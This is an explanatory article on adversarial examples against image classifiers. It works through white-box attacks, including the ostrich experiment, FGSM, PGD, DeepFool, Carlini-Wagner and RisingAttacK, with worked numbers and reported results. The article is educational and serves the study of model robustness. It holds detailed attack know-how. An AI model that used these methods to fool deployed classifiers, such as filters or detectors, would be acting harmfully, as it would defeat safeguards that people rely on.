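# Adversarial noise in images and video, and what access to a model's weights gives an attacker

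## What is an adversarial example, and how were ordinary photographs classified as ostriches?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while a person sees little or no change. The best-known examples are photographs. An attacker adds a faint pattern to a picture of, say, a truck, and an image classifier (a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) returns a different label, sometimes one the attacker chose beforehand. The attacker calculates the pattern for that picture, and usually for one particular model, so it is not random, although people call it "noise". The technical term is "perturbation".

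Researchers class this as evasion, an attack that leaves a model's training alone and changes only the inputs it receives afterwards. The problem is older than today's neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early instances to 1988 and to work on spam filters from 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when a team from Google, New York University and elsewhere got a leading image network to label a series of randomly chosen photographs as ostriches.

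### A picture as a list of numbers

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image has one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that the values lie between 0 and 1. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test set, is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Even a small colour photograph, 200 by 200 pixels, has 120,000.

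A neural network is a function that turns this list into a list of scores. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual design as a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of numbers, adds more numbers, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the numbers in the tables, called weights, and they stay fixed afterward. The last layer gives one raw score per class, called a logit, and a step called softmax turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1. The class with the highest score becomes the label.

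Suppose a toy network knows three classes and gives a photograph of a dog the logits 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for "ostrich". Softmax raises the constant e to each of these powers and divides each result by their total, which gives scores of about 0.876, 0.119 and 0.006. The highest score is for "dog", so that is the label. The loss measures how far this output is from a given label. Cross-entropy, a common loss, is the negative logarithm of that label's score, so here the loss is 0.13 for "dog" and 5.13 for "ostrich". Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss for the correct label. An attacker who wants the label "ostrich" keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to lower the loss for "ostrich".

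Which pixels should the attacker change, and in which direction? The input gradient answers this. It lists, for every pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value goes up. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper from 2013 that went online four years later, write out a closely related gradient for a small network with one hidden layer and a single output g:

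∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

Here xᵢ is one pixel value, δₖ is the output of the k-th hidden unit, vₖᵢ is the weight from the pixel to that unit, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the output. The formula is the chain rule from calculus, and deeper networks only make it longer. Because the weights appear in the formula, someone who has them can calculate every term for every pixel, while anyone else has to get the same information another way.

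"Little or no change" also has to be measured. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. The two norms can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. If an attacker shifts all 120,000 values of that small photograph by 0.01, the L∞ norm is 0.01 and the L2 norm is about 3.5. If the attacker shifts a single value by 0.5, both norms are 0.5, so the second perturbation is larger by L∞ but much smaller by L2. Researchers usually give an attack a budget, written ε, which is the largest perturbation allowed under their chosen norm. Carlini and Wagner say that no such norm perfectly measures what people notice.

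### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

In a targeted attack, the attacker aims for one chosen wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. This is easier because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, an attacker could run a targeted attack towards each wrong label and keep the result closest to the original image. A success rate therefore means little without knowing which kind of attack produced it. Getting a model to label a photograph of a dog as a similar breed is much easier than getting it to label the photograph as an ostrich.

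In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. (NIST's general definition also includes the training data, but for evasion attacks it covers only the architecture and parameters.) In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights but may be able to query the model. NIST divides query-based attacks by what the model returns. If it returns scores, the attacker can change a few pixels, see the score for "dog" fall from 0.876 to 0.871, and know that the change helped. If it returns only the label, the attacker sees no difference until the label changes, and so learns far less from each query. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

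Most outsiders do not have white-box access to a company's private model. The main reason to study it anyway, according to NIST, is to test a system against the worst case. If anyone can download a model's weights, white-box access is the ordinary case.

### Evasion before the ostriches

Biggio and colleagues came to the subject from computer security, where the attacker is a spammer or a malware author and the classifier is a filter. Their filter computes a number g(x) for each sample x, positive for "malicious" and negative for "legitimate". The attacker starts with a malicious sample and changes it to make g as low as possible while staying within a set distance of the original. At each step, the program computes the gradient of g, moves the sample slightly in the direction that lowers g, and pulls it back to the limit if it has gone too far. The sample fools the filter as soon as g is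 negative, but they advise lowering g further, since a slight change in the filter's threshold would otherwise undo the attack.

Biggio and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, with a linear support vector machine (an older and simpler classifier than a deep network) trained on 100 examples to tell a "3" from a "7". The attack could change the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, an average of about 6.4 per pixel. The classifier took the altered "3" for a "7", though the image only weakly resembled one. When they added a term to the attack's objective that rewarded similarity to real examples of a "7", the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

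The more practical test used PDF files, which a filter classified by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing a keyword can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add them. Five to ten additions were enough to get malicious files past a linear support vector machine almost every time. The small neural networks in the same test were harder to evade at first, because their output was so flat in many places that the gradient was close to zero and gave the attack no direction to follow. The extra term for likeness provided one, which reduced the networks' advantage.

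None of this required the changes to be invisible to a person. A malicious PDF, for example, has to keep working, but nobody is going to compare it with the original by eye.

### The ostrich experiment

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether a network that recognises objects well is stable, meaning that it gives the same label to a correctly classified picture and to one very close to it. Most people would have assumed so, since a tiny change to the pixels does not turn a dog into something else. To test this, the researchers chose a wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make the network produce it.

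Write x for the original image, r for the perturbation, f for the classifier and l for the label that the attacker wants. The task is then:

- minimise ‖r‖₂, the L2 norm of the perturbation,
- so that f(x + r) = l,
- and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

The last condition, called a box constraint, keeps the result a valid picture, because a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white.

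The second condition is the awkward one. A label does not shift gradually as the pixels change. It stays "dog", "dog", "dog" and then jumps, so it offers no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss, which does change smoothly, and solved an easier problem:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

This is a penalty method. The first term penalises large perturbations, the second penalises being far from "ostrich", and the constant c sets the weight of the first relative to the second. For a given c, a general-purpose optimisation routine called box-constrained L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno) finds a good r. It follows the gradient, but it also uses the changes in the gradient over its last few steps to estimate how the surface curves, and so chooses better steps than plain gradient descent would.

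The constant c sets how heavily the optimisation penalises the size of the change, r. If c is too high, r stays near zero and the model still labels the picture a dog. If c is very low, the model labels it an ostrich, but the change is larger than necessary. So the attacker runs the whole optimisation for one value of c, checks the label, adjusts c and runs it again. This is the line search. The original paper describes it as a search for the minimum c that works, which taken literally would favour large perturbations, since a lower c penalises size less. Carlini and Wagner restate the method more clearly, with the squared L2 norm in the first term. In their version, the attacker repeats the optimisation for several values of c, for instance by bisection, and looks for the one that gives an adversarial example at the smallest distance from the original picture.

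The answer is approximate because the loss surface of a neural network has many dips, and L-BFGS may stop in one that is not the lowest. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl. Any r that the method finds still changes the label, so the distances in the paper are upper limits on the smallest perturbation an attacker needs.

The network in the famous figure is AlexNet, a deep image classifier published in 2012 and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The left column shows photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly, the right column shows altered versions that look the same, and the middle column shows the difference between the two, magnified ten times to make it visible. AlexNet labelled every image in the right column "ostrich, Struthio camelus". According to the caption, the examples were chosen at random, with no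 selection afterwards. This matters because a handful of hand-picked failures would prove very little about a network.

The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. For its digit experiments, the paper defines distortion as the root mean square change in pixel value (the square root of the average squared change), with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If the same definition and scale apply to the AlexNet photographs, which the paper does not state outright but which fits how it sets up the problem, a typical pixel value moved by about 1.66 (0.006508 × 255) of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Reducing two small networks to 0% accuracy on their own MNIST training images took larger average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065, or about 15 and 17 grey levels.

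Szegedy and colleagues report that for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. Sixty-four photographs and one target label are a small sample, though, and they themselves call part of their evidence informal. They also tested QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They trained a car detector on top of it, and small perturbations made the detector miss cars it had recognised before. Many of the perturbations also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, and stronger random noise caused far fewer errors.

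The method relied on slow optimisation, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives as the reason that training networks on such images was not yet practical. Faster gradient methods soon replaced it.

NIST credits the Szegedy and Biggio groups with discovering adversarial examples independently, but at least one audience had apparently heard only of the Szegedy group's work. Slides for a Carnegie Mellon reading group in November 2014, later posted as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, suggest that someone try the same attack on a support vector machine, which the Biggio group had already done.

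"Reverse-engineering" can be a confusing term because people use it for three different jobs. In the AlexNet case, the attacker has the network and works backwards through it from a label to the pixels that produce it. In *When Not to Classify* (2017), the term means sending a hidden classifier many queries to learn its decision rule. In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2022) and the *RED* programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, a defender starts from the attack and works back to the perturbation, the attacker's aim or the tools used to make it.

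## How is the noise computed when the weights are known?

Someone who has a network's weights can compute the noise with backpropagation, the same procedure that trained the network. Backpropagation finds how fast the loss would change if any one of the numbers used to compute it changed. In a forward pass, the program runs the picture through the layers, computes the loss and stores each layer's output. In the backward pass, it works from the loss back through the layers in reverse order. At each layer, it multiplies the rates it has so far by that layer's derivatives, which gives the rates for the layer before.

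Training requires only the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. An attacker continues the backward pass through the first layer to the pixels, which gives the corresponding rate for each pixel value. Together these rates are the input gradient, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. Changing the pixel values one at a time and measuring the loss would take 120,000 extra forward passes for a 200 by 200 colour photograph.

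### Four pixels by hand

Take a classifier that sees four grey pixels and knows two labels. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. A positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "ostrich". Suppose that:

- w = (1, −2, 1, −1) and b = 0.8
- x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7)
- score = 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.8 = 0.4

The label is "dog". The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is what softmax reduces to with two labels, converts the score s into a probability of 0.599 for "dog". The cross-entropy loss is therefore 0.513.

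The next step works backwards from the loss to the pixels. The loss changes with the score at a rate of 0.599 − 1 = −0.401, and the score changes with each pixel at a rate equal to that pixel's weight. Multiplying the two rates gives the input gradient, (−0.401, 0.803, −0.401, 0.401). The loss for "dog" therefore rises if the first and third pixels get darker and the second and fourth get brighter.

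With an L∞ budget of ε = 0.1, the attacker moves every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss. The picture becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8). The score falls by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, to −0.1, so the label changes to "ostrich".

An attacker who chose each pixel's direction by coin toss could get any of 16 patterns of the same size, and only the calculated one flips the label. The next best patterns lower the score by 0.3, to 0.1, and half of the 16 raise it.

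### The fast gradient sign method

Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google turned this into a general attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Write g for the input gradient and η for the perturbation. For small changes, the loss behaves roughly like a straight line:

loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The L∞ budget lets each ηᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the other pixels do. The attacker can therefore make each term as large as possible on its own, by choosing ηᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and ηᵢ = −ε where it is negative. In short:

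η = ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It uses only the sign of the gradient. In the four-pixel example, the second pixel has twice as much influence as the others, but it changes by the same 0.1 because that is the most any pixel is allowed to change.

The straight-line approximation predicts a loss of 0.714 for the altered four-pixel picture, but the true loss is 0.744. The perturbation is still the best possible one for that picture because the score itself is linear. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* makes the same point about logistic regression, for which FGSM is exact. For a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s, an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

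For a deep network, the straight-line approximation may not hold all the way to the edge of the budget, but it often holds well enough. The paper's best-known figure shows a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels "panda". After an FGSM attack with ε = 0.007, GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon", though the two pictures look the same. On GoogLeNet's internal scale, 0.007 is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The attack pushed the picture away from "panda" without aiming for any particular new label.

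The MNIST experiment used a far larger ε of 0.25, which is a quarter of the way from black to white. A deep maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can see a change of that size, but they can still read the digits.

FGSM needs only one gradient computation per picture, which makes it useful for producing adversarial examples in bulk, for instance to train a network on them. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the label they want and subtracts the sign pattern instead of adding it. This version is much weaker, as the comparison below shows.

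### Projected gradient descent

The gradient describes the loss at the original picture. Halfway to the edge of the budget, some pixels may already need to move the other way. The obvious remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The usual form of this attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

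1. Shift every pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at the current picture and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. If a pixel value is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit. Do the same for values below 0 or above 1. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. If the label has not changed, start again from another random point.

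If a pixel has the value 0.60, with a budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.01, the random start might put it at 0.615. Two steps upwards take it to 0.635, and the projection reduces it to 0.63, the maximum the budget allows. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes the pixel back to 0.62, a correction FGSM cannot make because it takes only one step.

PGD starts from a random point because the loss surface has many peaks, and a climb from any one point may end on a low one. Even with several starts, it may miss the highest peak. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes the results as the "most-adversarial" examples within the budget but calls the search heuristic. A failed PGD attack therefore doesn't prove that a picture has no adversarial example nearby.

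PGD computes one gradient per step, so ten steps from a single start take about ten times as much computation as FGSM. Carlini and Wagner measured how much the extra steps help, using an earlier iterative version without the random start. They attacked Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, on 1,000 photographs that it had labelled correctly. For both gradient-sign methods, they tried different budgets and kept the smallest that worked. The table gives the success rate, with the average L∞ size of the successful perturbations in brackets. The last row is their own attack, described in a separate section below.

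| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ version | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

A single gradient step works as well as many if the attacker will accept any wrong label, but it almost never produces a specific label the attacker has chosen, however much noise is allowed.

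PGD suits most tests of a classifier, which measure how many pictures an attacker with a given budget can get misclassified. It is a poor way to find the smallest perturbation, because it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed and uses whatever budget it has. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), a paper on training more robust networks, still presents FGSM as the quick attack and PGD as the strong one.

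### DeepFool

DeepFool solves the reverse problem. It sets no budget and looks for the smallest change that produces any wrong label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a linear classifier like the one with four pixels. The pictures with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two labels, and the shortest way to a flat boundary is straight at it, at a right angle. For a picture with score s, that gives:

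- distance to the boundary = |s| / ‖w‖₂
- perturbation r = −(s / ‖w‖₂²) · w

In the four-pixel example, ‖w‖₂² is 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 7, so DeepFool's perturbation r is −(0.4/7) · w, or about (−0.057, 0.114, −0.057, 0.057). Its L2 norm is 0.151. An attacker who changes all four pixels by the same amount must change each by at least 0.08 to reach the boundary, which gives a larger L2 norm of 0.16. But DeepFool's perturbation has the larger L∞ norm, because it changes the second pixel by 0.114, which exceeds the earlier budget of 0.1.

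A deep network has a curved boundary between the current label and each other label, so DeepFool works in rounds. For each other label k, it computes the gap between the score for k and the score for the current label, and the gradient of that gap. It then estimates the distance to the boundary with k by dividing the size of the gap by the L2 norm of its gradient. DeepFool moves the picture to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats the process from there until the label changes. Finally, it multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, since the picture may otherwise stop exactly on the boundary.

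Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that fewer than three rounds are usually enough, but each round needs more than one gradient because the program must compare labels. On GoogLeNet, an attack took 0.8 seconds per picture, compared with 0.08 seconds for FGSM on the same graphics card. On one network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, it took 1.1 seconds. The L-BFGS method used for the ostrich examples took more than 50 seconds on that network and found perturbations of nearly the same size.

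On GoogLeNet, the average perturbation was 0.19% of the picture's own L2 norm for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM. Part of that gap comes from the way the comparison was set up. The DeepFool paper measured FGSM by its L2 norm, although FGSM is designed for L∞, and used one ε for the whole set of pictures, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. On four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were roughly 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's by L2, but about 2 to 3 times as large by L∞.

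DeepFool is a good choice for quickly estimating how close pictures lie to a network's nearest decision boundaries. It does not let the attacker choose the label, and the perturbation it finds may not be the smallest that works. Carlini and Wagner implemented DeepFool and ran it on Inception v3, where its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.91, compared with 0.32 for their own attack.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

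That attack is for someone who wants a chosen label and as small a change as possible, and who can afford to wait. Like the L-BFGS method, it adds a penalty for size to a penalty for having the wrong label. With δ for the perturbation and t for the target label, it minimises:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c now multiplies the second term, so a larger c puts more weight on reaching the target. The main change is in f, which uses the logits Z directly:

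f(x′) = max( largest Z(x′)ᵢ for any label i other than t, minus Z(x′)ₜ ; −κ )

The toy network from the previous section gave a photograph the logits 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for "ostrich". With "ostrich" as the target, f is 5 − 0 = 5. If the attack changes the logits to 2.5, 1 and 2.6, "ostrich" is ahead, and with κ = 0, f stays at zero as long as that is true. Making "ostrich" more certain then no longer improves the objective, and only shrinking the perturbation does. A κ above zero makes the attack continue until "ostrich" leads by that margin, which helps if the picture also has to fool a different model.

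Cross-entropy never reaches zero in this way, and it also makes the constant c hard to set. Carlini and Wagner found that when a network is confident about a picture, the gradient of a softmax-based loss averages about 2⁻²⁰ at the start of the search and is about 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example. If c is large enough to get the search moving, it is hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end, and the optimisation moves quickly towards the target label while doing little to keep the noise small.

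"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares seven versions of the objective function f and calls cross-entropy the worst. In its table, however, cross-entropy did better than some of the others for random targets on MNIST. It succeeded every time, with perturbations about a quarter larger than those of the best version, while three other versions failed on roughly half the images.

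Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner avoid clipping by writing each pixel of the altered picture as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and optimising u instead. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every value of u gives a valid pixel. With the best version of f, this change of variables made little difference, giving an average L2 norm of 3.47 for random targets, compared with 3.41 for plain clipping.

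The program uses binary search to find the smallest value of c that still produces the target label. In their comparison of the seven versions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per picture. This was more than usually needed, since the optimiser tended to come close to its final answer within 1,000 steps. None of their attacks took more than a few minutes per picture.

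*Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019) reports results for attacks with fewer gradient steps on ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier. In the average case, ten steps of PGD reached the target label 94.6% of the time, with noise that had an L2 norm of about 14. The Carlini–Wagner attack reached it 99.9% of the time with an L2 norm of 0.89. It used nine values of c and 30 steps for each, a total of 270 steps, or 27 times as many as PGD. With 1,000 steps for each value, the norm fell to 0.48.

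On Inception v3, the perturbation for a random target had an average L2 norm of 0.96, spread over 268,203 pixel values, so the typical change was less than half a grey level. Saving the picture rounds every value to a whole grey level, which can spoil the attack. Carlini and Wagner round the picture and, where necessary, repair it by adjusting one value at a time. Their success rates count only rounded pictures.

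The attack also has versions for other norms. The L∞ version penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth whenever it succeeds. The L0 version minimises the number of altered pixels by repeatedly finding the pixel that contributes least and freezing it at its original value. On Inception v3, it had to change an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels to get any wrong label and 410 to get a random target label.

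Carlini and Wagner also say that they can give an ImageNet picture any label they like by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which changes the value by one grey level, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages in their table fit this claim only when any wrong label will do. The average change is about one and a half grey levels for random target labels and two and a half for the least likely label.

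### White-box attacks in 2025 and 2026

RisingAttacK, a recent attack from North Carolina State University, controls the order of a classifier's top answers, not only which comes first. For example, an attacker might want the classifier to rank "car" first, "tree" second and "table" third for a photograph of a dog. The attack, described in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025), extends an idea that DeepFool also uses, which is to replace the network with a linear approximation, solve that problem, and repeat.

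At each step, the program computes the input gradient of every logit that matters for the ranking. These gradients are the rows of the Jacobian, which gives a linear approximation of how the logits change with the input. Under this approximation, each ranking requirement, such as "car" above "tree", becomes a linear inequality. The program then solves a quadratic program to find the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that satisfies all the inequalities.

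A photograph of the size used here has about 150,000 pixel values, too many for an ordinary solver to handle quickly. But changes that don't affect the ranking only make the perturbation larger, so the program uses a singular value decomposition to find the few directions of change that do affect it. For a list of K labels there are at most 6K of these directions, or 180 for a list of 30. The program solves the smaller problem in those directions and converts the answer back to pixels. Until the ranking is right, it looks for the smallest change from the current picture, to reach the right ranking quickly. After that, it looks for the smallest change from the original picture, to reduce the perturbation.

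The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five random target lists of each length. The four models were two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and two transformers, ViT-B and DEiT-B. Each attack had either 30 or 60 steps. The table shows the success rates in per cent with 60 steps, first for RisingAttacK and then for QuadAttacK, the best earlier method.

| Labels in the list | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DEiT-B |
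|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 93.9 / 100.0 | 97.9 / 100.0 |
| 5 | 95.6 / 99.7 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 57.1 / 99.8 | 99.9 / 99.8 |
| 10 | 99.4 / 98.7 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 99.4 / 91.3 | 100.0 / 97.6 |
| 20 | 83.1 / 83.4 | 98.1 / 83.4 | 98.6 / 78.3 | 99.6 / 96.1 |
| 30 | 66.4 / 20.8 | 40.7 / 0 | 95.3 / 32.7 | 51.5 / 6.4 |

With 30 steps and 30 labels, QuadAttacK failed on all four models. RisingAttacK succeeded on 55.7% of attempts against ViT-B, 6% against DEiT-B and almost none against the two convolutional networks.

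Paniagua and colleagues say that RisingAttacK consistently beats QuadAttacK. This is true of their combined score, which multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of perturbation sizes, but not of success rates alone. For five labels on ViT-B, RisingAttacK succeeded on 57.1% of attempts and QuadAttacK on 99.8%, yet RisingAttacK still had the better combined score because its successful perturbations were so much smaller. RisingAttacK has the higher success rate when the list of labels is long.

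Long lists also need more visible noise. On ResNet-50, the average L∞ norm rose from 0.006 for one label to 0.051 for 30. Paniagua and colleagues treat a change as invisible below 8/255 (about 0.031). The 60 steps also take a lot of computation. Each step needs a gradient for every logit in the Jacobian, which for 30 labels means 181 gradients per step and more than 10,000 per picture. With 30 labels on ViT-B, RisingAttacK took 43 seconds and QuadAttacK took 5. With a single label, RisingAttacK was faster on every model.

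NC State (2025) reports that the technique could manipulate all of the most widely used computer vision systems, which is a broader claim than the paper makes. The paper's experiments covered four image classifiers, introduced between 2016 and 2021, and the attacker had the weights of each.

Other recent work looks at how much computation an attack needs. Projection is fast under L∞, where the program clips each pixel separately, but slower under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compares PGD and similar attacks with Frank–Wolfe attacks, which need no projection. At each step, a Frank–Wolfe attack finds the point in the allowed region that is furthest in the direction given by the gradient and moves part of the way there, so it never leaves the region. Under L1, that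 point puts all of the allowed change into a single pixel value. A basic attack that starts from the original picture and takes 20 steps therefore changes at most 20 values.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measure computation by counting forward and backward passes through the network, so one gradient takes two passes. They start with a large pool of attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner do. For each picture they keep the smallest perturbation that any attack finds, because no single attack is best on every picture and every model. To save passes, their program builds a set of attacks step by step. At each step it adds either a new attack or more passes for one already chosen, whichever brings the most improvement per pass. Some attacks are given only 100 to 200 passes, because running them longer rarely helps.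 With 4,000 passes in total, the L2 set did at least as well as AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 12 of 13 models trained to resist adversarial noise.

All these methods depend on a gradient that indicates which changes to the input will cause an error. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning, letting the network guess a label and reinforcing correct guesses. On CIFAR-10, PGD cut a six-layer network's accuracy to 5% after ordinary training, but only to 56% after reinforcement learning. The second network's gradients were smaller and changed direction erratically from one step to the next, so PGD made little progress. That network still had adversarial examples, because its accuracy dropped sharply when Zou and colleagues applied perturbations computed on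 an ordinary network.

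## Why does calculated noise work when random noise does not?

Random noise usually leaves a classifier's label unchanged, even when it is much stronger than calculated noise. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which changes each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Calculated perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

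The same paper compares the two kinds of noise at nearly equal strength. A small network with two hidden layers misread 2% of unaltered test digits. Gaussian noise of strength 0.06 raised its error rate to 2.2%, and calculated noise of strength 0.062 raised it to 100%.

### Adding up 150,528 small changes

Most of this gap comes from many small changes adding up. Suppose a linear classifier like the one with four pixels takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the score, which measures how far "dog" is ahead of "ostrich", starts at 5. The attacker may shift every value by 0.004, about one grey level.

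Each shift moves the score by 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.00004. If the attacker picks every direction to lower the score, it falls by 150,528 × 0.00004, or about 6.02, and the label becomes "ostrich". If the attacker picks the directions by coin toss, most of the shifts cancel out. The sum of n random steps of equal size is typically only √n steps from zero, and √150,528 is about 388, so the score moves by about 388 × 0.00004 = 0.016, up or down. Repeating the coin tosses is hopeless, because a fall of 5 would be more than 300 standard deviations from the average.

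The calculated pattern moves the score √n times as far as a typical random pattern of the same size. That factor is 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for the photograph. If the weights differ in size, the factor is smaller under an L∞ budget but still √n under an L2 budget. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the √n factor for linear classifiers, up to a constant.

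Deep networks are not linear, but *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) showed that nearly the same rule holds if the boundary between two labels is close to flat near the picture. To test this, the researchers limited the attacker to m randomly chosen directions out of d and looked for the smallest perturbation that still changed the label. The theory predicts that it will be √(d/m) times as large as the smallest perturbation in any direction. On four networks, with 1,000 pictures each, the average was within 10% of the prediction, even when the attacker could use only 1% of the directions. With that limit, the necessary perturbation was only about ten times as large.

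The noise does not have to look random. Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation entirely out of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", repeated faintly at different sizes and positions. It changed a photograph's label to "pineapple", although the photograph looked unchanged.

The √n ratio doesn't explain why calculated noise can be too small to notice. Calculated noise would still be 388 times as efficient as random noise if the nearest boundary were so far away that only an obvious change could reach it, but then there would be no adversarial examples. A full explanation also has to show why the boundary is so close.

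### How far each layer can stretch a change

Szegedy and colleagues looked for an answer in the way a network amplifies small changes. For each layer k, they computed a number Lₖ such that

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ · ‖r‖

where φₖ(x) is the layer's output and r is a change to its input. In a fully connected layer, Lₖ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can lengthen any vector. The step that replaces negative outputs with zero cannot lengthen a change, and neither can max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small area.

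For AlexNet, the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Their product is about 793,000, so a change to the picture can grow by at most that factor on its way through these eight layers. These figures leave out AlexNet's normalisation layers.

Szegedy and colleagues note that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not mean that they exist. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 2 higher than the logit for "cat". With a bound of 793,000, no perturbation with an L2 norm below about 0.0000018 can change the label. Changing a single pixel by one grey level already has a norm of 0.004, so the guarantee is useless in practice. With a bound of 1, the guarantee would cover every perturbation up to an L2 norm of about 1.4.

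The true amplification is probably far below 793,000. A single change would have to line up with the most sensitive direction of the first layer, come out pointing in the most sensitive direction of the second, and so on through all eight layers to reach that figure. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* calls the explanation unpersuasive because the bound describes the worst case over all possible inputs, while an adversarial example depends on what the network does near one picture. Szegedy and colleagues say the bounds do not explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another.

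### Rare pockets or a nearby wall?

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the input space. These pockets would be so improbable that a test set almost never contains an image from one, yet so numerous that there is one near virtually every picture. The paper compared them to the rational numbers, which are found arbitrarily close to any point on the number line.

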